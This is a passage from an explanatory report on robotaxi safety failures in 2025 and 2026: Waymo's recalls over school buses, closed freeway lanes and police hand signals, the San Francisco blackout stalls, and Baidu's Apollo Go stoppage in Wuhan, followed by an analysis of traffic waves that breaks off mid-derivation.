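Waymo's engineers found the interaction in October while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritised waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

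### The violations after the repair

On 5 November 2025, the day the update began, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district to reassure it about the software. The district's lawyer replied that five of the 19 violations had occurred after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars may still have been running the old version, so those five do not show that the repair failed. The 20th violation is stronger evidence that it did, because the citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to a district spokesman in CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

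The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. The district's police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district about the risk, as Wilkins recounts in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

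On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to investigate whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the new software.

That finding shows that the problem continued, but not that it got worse. The defective software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair lasted almost a year. The investigation also covers more than the repaired defect. NHTSA had asked Waymo about any car that passed a bus while its stop arm was out or just beginning to extend. That would include a car that never slowed for the bus, whereas the recall concerned cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on. The later incidents could therefore come from the original defect, a different one, or both, and NHTSA has said it will look for the causes.

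Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is some evidence of improvement, though schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, the company's director of software engineering, Pierre Kreitmann, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both kinds of situation later caused trouble.

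The first known failures came within six months. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. Then on 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger that month. He said he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. He said police chased it until it left the freeway.

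Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Waymo reported that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, and it mentioned the prioritisation problem only for the Bay Area, so the Phoenix cars seem to have had only the first problem.

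To see how a car could end up choosing a closed lane, suppose that its planning software scores each possible path by the harm it expects. Waymo has given no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Staying in the open lanes means a tight merge between two trucks, which the software scores at 20. Entering a real construction zone would score 100, but the software puts the chance that the cones mark a closure at only 15 percent. The expected harm is then

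0.15 × 100 = 15

which is lower than 20, so the car drives between the cones. The closed lane may look even better because it contains no traffic.

Engineers could correct this by improving the recognition. If that raised the probability to 30 percent, the closed lane would score 30 and the car would merge. Doubling the penalty for construction zones to 200 would also make the car merge. But if the probability were 5 percent, the doubled penalty would give a score of only 10, and the car would again enter the closed lane. In this example, the choice depends on both the recognition and the ranking, which may be why Waymo wrote "and/or".

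The June remedy addressed both causes. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. It finished installing the software on 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but press accounts put the return in July. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix, the first city. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

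### The November incidents

The repair did not prevent further incidents. In its second filing on closed lanes, numbered 26E086, Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. The last three happened three days after Waymo changed its approved operating conditions to keep its cars away from closed lanes, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report.

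California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, the DMV dated this incident to 5 November and a confrontation with police to the following day. The Burlingame entries therefore fall within the period of Waymo's first eight incidents. They are almost certainly separate from the three entries Waymo reported for 9 November, since the accounts could describe the same event only if one date were wrong by four days. It is less clear whether the Burlingame cars entered together, because Kelety describes a single incident while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* refers to separate occasions.

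The confrontation with police took place on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, using patrol cars to hold back all the traffic on the freeway so that debris could be cleared ahead. The Waymo car drove past the stopped traffic, went briefly onto the shoulder and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to use their vehicles to block it.

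Traffic breaks are common in California but unfamiliar to many drivers from elsewhere. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of them when he first encountered one. He slowed down anyway, because he could tell from the police car swerving across the lanes with its lights on that he shouldn't pass. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that the social part was always going to be hard for robotaxis.

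The June repair may have been too narrow to help. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described this as applying when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can run a traffic break on any stretch of freeway. If the description is exact, Waymo repaired the response to police only in the setting where it had failed before, and the same weakness appeared in another setting.

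On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rules it had adopted in April allowed it to restrict only part of the service, so rides on city streets continued. The order also covers driverless testing, and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November it filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles, although it still had no software remedy.

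### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other November recall, numbered 26E087, concerned a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

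On this account, the car recognised the signal to stop and obeyed it, but did not retain the order when a truck passed in front of the person who gave it. The order still applied while that person was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, as it discarded the pedestrian's tracking history.

The obvious correction, making the car wait until the officer waves it on, would leave it stuck if the officer finished directing traffic and walked away while a bus blocked the car's view. The car would then sit at a green light and hold up everyone behind it. Waymo's engineers therefore had to decide how long an order lasts once the officer is out of sight and what evidence cancels it, balancing the risk of moving too early against the risk of waiting too long.

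### Trade-offs and gaps

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed. The water swept it into a creek. The error was in how the software responded to the water it had detected.

SFist guesses that Waymo overcorrected because its earlier cars sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. Nobody has confirmed this, and the cause field in Waymo's report is blank. The guess is plausible, though, because any software that has to tell shallow water from deep will sometimes misjudge the depth, so reducing needless stops also means that more cars drive into floods.

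The school-bus defect is the strongest example of emergent behaviour, because it arose only when two separately harmless functions combined. The Bay Area lane entries are a weaker example. They occurred when the reasonable aim of avoiding freeway hazards combined with uncertainty about the cones, but engineers could have looked for that conflict in advance. The flooding incidents involved a simpler trade-off, in which the car detected the danger but responded wrongly by slowing down.

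The Phoenix entries came from a gap in perception, since missing a closure sign is enough to explain them. The hand-signal crash came from a gap in memory. The traffic break is harder to classify because the video is consistent with two explanations. The car may not have recognised what the patrol cars were doing, or it may have recognised it but given too much weight to making progress.

These categories call for different repairs. If the software fails to recognise closure signs, training it on more examples may fix the problem, and engineers can measure the improvement by testing it on signs that were not in its training data. Changing a priority is riskier because the new ranking applies whenever the two aims conflict, including in many situations that nobody considered when making the change.

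### Why a repair is hard to verify

Engineers who correct a handwritten rule can read the changed line and trace what depends on it, but they cannot do this with a learned policy, and further training to correct one response can shift others. Waymo does not specify in its filings which parts of its software are learned, but the August 2025 update shows the difficulty. A change to prediction altered how cars behaved at school buses, through a feature that nobody had changed. The correction also changed the software, so it could in principle have had side effects of its own.

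Waymo reported that it had validated the school-bus correction before installing it. The first cars received the new version six days after the decision to deploy it. That is enough time for engineers to replay recorded encounters and confirm that the car now waits. Such a test is good evidence about the recorded encounters, but much weaker evidence about other situations, such as a bus stopped beyond a bend or one whose arm begins to move just as the car arrives. Engineers can vary the recordings in simulation, but they choose the variations, so they can miss the failures that matter most, which are those they have not thought of.

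They also have to test for the opposite mistake of stopping unnecessarily. If they count only closed-lane entries, a car that halts whenever it sees an orange cone will get a perfect score, even though it may stop in fast traffic because a cone has blown onto the shoulder.

Experience on the road is the final test of a repair, but it is slow because these incidents are rare and a month without one proves little. The DMV and Waymo could both reasonably have regarded the summer as a sign that the June repair had worked. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September and its fleet kept growing, so its cars met more closures and unfamiliar layouts. An increase in incidents could therefore reflect worse software or more driving. To tell which, a regulator would need to know how many closures and school buses the cars had met and how many they had handled correctly.

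Because of these difficulties, Waymo has repeatedly restricted where its cars drive. After the San Antonio flood, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Restrictions are easier to check than a retrained policy, but they depend on knowing where the danger is. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets. The 9 November entries likewise came three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions. A complete ban on freeway driving is the only such restriction that doesn't require Waymo to predict where hazards will occur.

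The recall system is poorly suited to determining whether a repair works. The company itself describes the defect and reports when the remedy is complete. Waymo filed the school-bus recall more than three weeks after every affected car had begun running the new software, so the filing could not have served as a check before installation. NHTSA's school-bus query began almost a year after the update. In the flooding case, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

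### The argument from crash rates

Waymo's best defence is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The company claims 95 percent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse, and 82 percent fewer that cause any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers had in 2025 (Engadget, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*). The institute's lower figure does not conflict with Waymo's figures, because a car can avoid most severe crashes and still have a fair number of minor ones.

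Waymo measures its safety by comparing the crash rate on its "rider-only" miles, those without a human driver aboard, with a human benchmark. Human drivers also cover country roads and icy roads on which robotaxis seldom or never go, so a fair benchmark has to match the places and conditions in which Waymo operates. People leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and Waymo's advantage look smaller. Figures for serious injuries largely avoid that problem but are based on fewer events. Waymo also has an obvious interest in showing that its cars are safer.

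Even so, NPR noted that separate analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* supported the company's claim. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports, from federal data, that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling. Waymo's vehicles are most likely substantially safer than human drivers, but this advantage does not extend to robotaxis in general. Engadget notes that Tesla's robotaxis had more crashes than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

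If Waymo's cars do prevent most serious crashes, taking them off the road would probably injure more people than it protected. Critics who list alarming incidents often fail to answer this strong argument. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of allegedly dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis. Waymo called such events largely isolated, and hundreds is a small number compared with half a million trips a week. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board compared their rate with that of its cars before it decided on the recall.

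But crash rates contain almost no information about these behaviours. Neither the closed-lane entries nor the school-bus defect caused a collision, so injury figures would be the same if they had never happened. Waymo argues that the cars that passed school buses could still detect and avoid a child, since all their sensors were working. This does distinguish them from a human driver who passes a bus because he is looking at his phone, but a child can still step out from in front of the bus too close for any car to stop.

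An average can also hide a risk concentrated in one setting. Most of Waymo's miles are ordinary driving on city streets, and an excellent record there could outweigh a poor one in construction zones. Road crews would be exposed to that risk but gain little from safer rides downtown.

Cars in a fleet also repeat one another's errors more than human drivers usually do. When one person drives between the cones, the next driver may well notice the closure. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars made the same mistake because they were running the same software in similar conditions. A crew that sees one robotaxi enter its lane therefore has reason to expect another. This uniformity also caused many Waymo cars to stall at once during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

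A good average safety record is therefore a reason to let the cars operate, but it cannot show that they are safe next to a road crew or a school bus. California's order is consistent with both points, since it let Waymo keep operating in cities but barred it from freeways until the company could produce evidence about freeways. Austin's school district had asked for a similar limit, with no robotaxis for a few hours a day while children were boarding buses, but it had no power to require it.

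## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis began to stall at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. On 31 March 2026 about 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on busy roads in Wuhan. In both cities many cars stopped at about the same time, so something they shared must have caused it.

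### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. In some cases the software also requests confirmation from a remote assistant, and the car waits until someone answers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later.

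Traffic signals began to fail around noon. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests from its cars rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

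Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

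Waymo points out that the total of 1,593 includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The total therefore overstates how often a robotaxi blocked a dark intersection. But it doesn't show how long the worst stops lasted, which Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret.

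*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were on hold for most of the time, including much of one 53-minute call. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

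SFMTA concedes that its staff's records are not meant to measure the effects of robotaxis, and that those effects can be hard to separate from those of the power cut. Still, the records give reason to doubt Waymo's description of the early afternoon. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car blocking traffic, and the calls to the hotline began around 3 p.m.

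Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides does not take cars off the street, and they would have met more dark signals on their way back to the depot. Some of Waymo's own facilities had also lost power.

### Lost contact or too many requests

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had knocked out cellular service and cut the cars off from their remote assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith added that the cars might have rejected every path the assistants suggested, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle.

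Waymo's account is closest to the last of these, although the company blames the volume of requests, not the way it sorted them. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, on a hearing in March 2026, still repeats the theory that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network died.

The backlog is the better supported explanation. Waymo gave it in a formal response to its regulator, and it fits the timing, since the signals had been failing for five hours before the requests surged. Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants also had to serve its entire fleet, which then had more than 2,500 cars in several cities. But only Waymo has the logs, and a patchy phone network could have slowed some of the assistants' answers.

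### How a queue leaves cars standing

Waymo's filing gives no request rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 600 cars are on the road and remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour:

600 ÷ 60 = 10 requests a minute

The staff are using a quarter of their capacity, and nobody waits.

Then the lights go out, and each car sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 600 cars kept moving, they would send 60 requests a minute, 20 more than the staff can clear, so a queue forms. It does not grow forever, because a car standing in the queue reaches no new intersections and sends no new requests. The queue settles when the cars that are still driving send exactly 40 requests a minute:

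cars driving ÷ 10 = 40, so 400 cars are driving

The other 200 are standing still. Staff release 40 of them a minute, so each car waits 200 ÷ 40 = 5 minutes.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a car drives for *T* minutes and then waits for *W* minutes, it sends one request every *T* + *W* minutes. With *N* cars and staff who clear *s* requests a minute, a settled queue requires *N* ÷ (*T* + *W*) = *s*, and therefore

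*W* = *N* ÷ *s* − *T*

Here *N* ÷ *s* is 15 minutes. As long as the cars drive for at least 15 minutes between requests, no lasting queue forms.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Requests a minute if every car keeps moving | Cars standing | Wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 50 | 120 | 3 |
| 10 | 60 | 200 | 5 |
| 5 | 120 | 400 | 10 |

Real requests arrive in bunches, so a few cars would wait even below the limit. Such a system still gives little warning. In the table, the request rate can quadruple with almost no visible effect, but a further 50% increase leaves a third of the fleet stopped. Waymo's history fits that pattern, since the company wrote that the confirmation checks it introduced during its early deployment had worked in smaller outages. Adding cars without adding staff also reduces the margin. With 1,200 cars and the same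 staff, the wait in the ten-minute case would be 20 minutes instead of five.

The example so far assumes that every answer gets a car moving. In a real jam, some robotaxis are stuck behind others, and if they also send requests, the staff spend time on cars that cannot move whatever the answer. Suppose a quarter of the answers go to such cars. Staff then release only 30 cars a minute, so 300 cars are driving, 300 are standing, and the wait doubles to 300 ÷ 30 = 10 minutes. The extra standing cars block still more cars, which send more useless requests. If half the answers are wasted, 400 cars stand for 20 minutes each.

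Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in San Francisco. Clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately. If the system always helped the longest-waiting car first, it could end up working on the one at the back of the line.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan's police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic and called the police.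 HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a man who couldn't reach anyone with the SOS button and spent nearly two hours in a car on an elevated road, with trucks speeding past on both sides.

Police reported no injuries and did not mention collisions, but Internet Info Agency (2026) reported within two days that vehicles had rear-ended stopped robotaxis, and later Chinese accounts agree. There were probably several such crashes, but none is known to have hurt anyone.

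The cause is much less certain than many accounts suggest. The usual explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered the same fallback in every car, stopping in its lane. The police notice gave only a "system failure" as the cause and called that finding preliminary. Customer service staff told passengers there was a network problem. Experts quoted by Internet Info Agency then inferred that a broken communication link was the likely cause. By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a large Chinese news site, was stating the cloud explanation as fact without naming a source.

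NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, gives a rival explanation. It states that a preliminary inquiry blamed Baidu's engineers, who had allegedly ordered cars to stop where they were, mid-trip, to collect data. This explanation is at least attributed to an official finding, but the account is second-hand, and the final report that NOWnews expected by the end of May has not appeared publicly. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted in September that Baidu had still published neither the cause nor its corrections.

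The size of the fleet suggests that not every car stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the number of driverless Apollo Go cars in Wuhan at more than 1,000, while Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts it at about 400. Not all of them would have been on the road at nine in the evening, but 100 stopped cars would be less than a tenth of the first figure and about a quarter of the second. A failure in one server or one part of the network, or a command sent to a chosen group, could have affected only some of the cars.

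Nothing published so far settles why the cars in Wuhan stopped. If the cloud explanation is right, the stop was a systemic failure much like San Francisco's, in which a cautious rule did harm because so many cars applied it at once. If engineers ordered the stop, the cars carried out the command correctly and the cause was an ordinary human error, made worse because a central command reached so many cars.

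China's regulators stopped issuing new permits in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities, although Apollo Go's rivals kept running their existing services. An industry-wide safety review ended in late June and regulators gradually resumed issuing permits, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported on 23 July. Apollo Go had suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Residents could hail its cars again from early August, but only in a few outlying districts, away from the crowded centre.

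### Why identical cars stop together

Cars running the same software request help at the same threshold, so a change in conditions that pushes one car over it tends to push the others over it too.

Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each stop in a lane for 10 minutes once in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, the average number of cars stopped at any moment is

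1,000 × 10 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 0.17

In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car might stop for 10 minutes in every 1,000 hours of service. If the stops are independent, most of the time no car is stopped, and two are rarely stopped at once. If all the stops share one cause, each car's record is the same, but all 1,000 cars stop together for 10 minutes about once every six weeks of continuous service. A regulator who looked only at stops per car or per mile could not tell the two fleets apart.

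Besides sharing software, the cars in San Francisco all depended on one pool of assistants. The power cut that produced the extra requests also hit Waymo's facilities and raised emergency calls in the city by about 40 percent, so the people who might have moved the cars were especially busy when the cars needed moving.

Cars can also stop together because several follow one into the same place. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* describes a small case from 2024. A Waymo car returning to its depot one night pulled over in a coned-off area at a ramp to Highway 101. Its only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars in the Bay Area did not then use without a human driver. Pulling out of traffic was sensible for that car, but other vehicles followed it into the closure, and six Waymos got stuck there. Waymo's roadside staff cleared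 the lanes within 30 minutes.

Human drivers also followed the first Waymo, so the shared software cannot be the whole reason. A car driving past cones looks like evidence that the way is open, whether a person or software is driving it. The robotaxis also all had the same restriction on using the freeway, so none of them could leave by the route a person would have taken.

### A stop that is safe for the car but not for the city

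A car that stops in its lane creates more risk when many others have stopped nearby, even though it behaves the same way. Engineers can make a good case for a single car stopping, because it is no longer moving towards anything, its hazard lights are on, other drivers can go round it, and someone will deal with it in a few minutes. The last two assumptions hold only while stops are rare. When dozens of cars stop in one district, the next lane or street may also be blocked, and the people who would deal with them have a queue.

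Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that the minimal risk condition reduces the danger of a collision but relies on the surroundings being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. Their survey lists 11 reports from 2022 to 2026. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. During a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance crew.

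The survey shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does. It draws its cases from news reports and public hearings, describes them as a small sample, and includes no count of the stops that prevented a crash. Some cases do not involve stopping, such as one in which a car drove through an emergency scene.

The survey proposes that cars should learn to recognise officials and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. One system it cites recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. These abilities could have helped in San Francisco, where firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and finally have to move the car themselves. The survey's other main proposal, better remote guidance and remote driving, would have been less useful there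 because it relies on staff who were already overwhelmed.

Smith has argued for four years that *J3016* should set a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. The standard would also affect which level of automation companies can claim for a robotaxi, since a level 3 system can depend on a person to take over and a level 4 system cannot. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a robotaxi that pauses in a live lane while it waits for advice, in a way that a human driver would not. Nobody is sitting in a robotaxi to take over, so the label would cast doubt on the claim that the car can do without a driver.

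A minimum standard that forbids cars from staying stopped in a lane could cause harm if engineers met it badly. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because it tried to pull over after hitting her. The standard could exempt damaged vehicles, but the Waymo cars had working sensors, and nearly all of them later drove on. In Wuhan, a passenger interviewed in HK01's report recalled that his car eventually drove itself to the shoulder. If it could have done so from the start, its stop in the lane was a design failure.

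A minimum standard for minimal risk conditions might still not cover the San Francisco stops. A car waiting for confirmation has not necessarily given up its trip, so Waymo could say that it had paused without entering a fallback. California's two-minute measure avoids that argument because it counts how long a car is stuck, whatever the company calls the stop.

### Fewer requests and fewer human checks

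By the end of January 2026 Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said at the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the queue example, marking the region this way is the most effective remedy available, because it reduces requests instead of adding staff who would have little to do on most days.

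The drawback is that nobody checks the car's reading of the intersection. If the check was meant to catch working signals mistaken for dark ones, its value depends on how many signals are out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one signal in 1,000 is out on an ordinary day and that the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. Among a million signals, about 1,000 are dark and the car misreads about 1,000 others as dark. Half of its "dark" readings are wrong, so a human check is valuable. In a blackout where nine signals in ten are out, 10,000 signals include 9,000 dark ones and 1,000 working ones, of which the car misreads one. Only about one "dark" reading in 9,000 is then wrong, and checking them all would waste the assistants' time.

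Waymo's change therefore does more than lower standards. It makes the fleet less dependent on a shared queue, but somewhat dependent on a shared map that has to mark the region correctly. If power returns and the region stays marked, half the "dark" readings are wrong again and no one is checking them. A car would treat a red light as a four-way stop, and every car in the region could make the same mistake. Each car would still stop and look for crossing traffic first, which limits the danger.

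An assistant may also notice things other than the signal, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, as happened at some intersections during the blackout. A car that no longer requests confirmation at a dark junction has to detect the officer by itself. Waymo's cars have had trouble with police hand signals, as the crash of 8 May 2026 showed, though there is no evidence that the new procedure played any part in that crash.

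Experts disagree about how much the cars should rely on people. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer. He based this partly on the lost-contact theory, but the queue of requests is also a reason to reduce human involvement in routine confirmations. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants more human capacity and federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The two positions are compatible if cars stop sending requests that add little and companies keep enough staff to handle the important ones.

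Waymo's remedies were aimed at blackouts, but the next mass stop had a different trigger. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars blocked streets around San Francisco's fireworks celebrations, which drew more than 100,000 people. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor wrote that the manual overrides, which let emergency workers move a car, had reportedly not worked as designed. An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could cut power and phone service and block roads at once, and a message that the signals are out would not tell a car which streets are passable. Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, thinks the December blackout should prompt regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

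## Traffic waves and automatic cruise control

The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco shared software and a pool of remote staff. Cars without such links can also bring one another to a halt just by following the car in front. Traffic engineers used to attribute jams to bottlenecks such as on-ramps and tunnels, but in the 1990s physicists simulated traffic on a uniform road and found that jams formed anyway once the road was crowded enough. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues tested this with real drivers in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008).

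In one experiment, researchers put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres in circumference and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h while following the car ahead safely. Traffic flowed evenly at first. Then small differences in spacing grew, and within about three minutes five cars stood in a jam while cars elsewhere on the track drove at about 40 km/h. Cars left the front of the jam as others joined the back, so the jam travelled backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h, about as fast as jams move on real highways.

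Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck only triggers a jam, by raising the density of traffic above a critical value beyond which any small fluctuation grows. For their experiment, they chose a density at which their model predicted a jam, with little more than ten metres of road per car, including the car's own length. The experiment shows that a jam can form without an obstacle, but it provides little evidence about how many motorway jams start that way.

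### When a ripple grows from car to car

Adaptive cruise control, now common in ordinary cars, holds the speed the driver sets and slows down to keep a gap to the car ahead. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to work out on paper whether a line of such cars will produce waves. They call the line string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next.

Suppose the car ahead drives at speed *u* and the following car at speed *v*, with a gap *s* between them. The controller wants a gap of *s*₀ + *T*·*v*, where *s*₀ is the gap at a standstill and *T* is the desired time gap in seconds. It sets the acceleration by adding a response to the speed difference and a response to the spacing error:

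acceleration = *kv*·(*u* − *v*) + *ks*·(*s* − *s*₀ − *T*·*v*)

The numbers *kv* and *ks*, called gains, determine how strongly the car reacts to each. The gap changes at the rate *u* − *v*, so differentiating the equation once and collecting terms gives

*v*″ + (*kv* + *ks*·*T*)·*v*′ + *ks*·*v* = *kv*·*u*′ + *ks*·*u*

Now let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall gently in a regular ripple with frequency *ω*, in radians per second. The follower's speed ripples at the same frequency but with a different size. If *G* is the follower's ripple divided by the leader's, then

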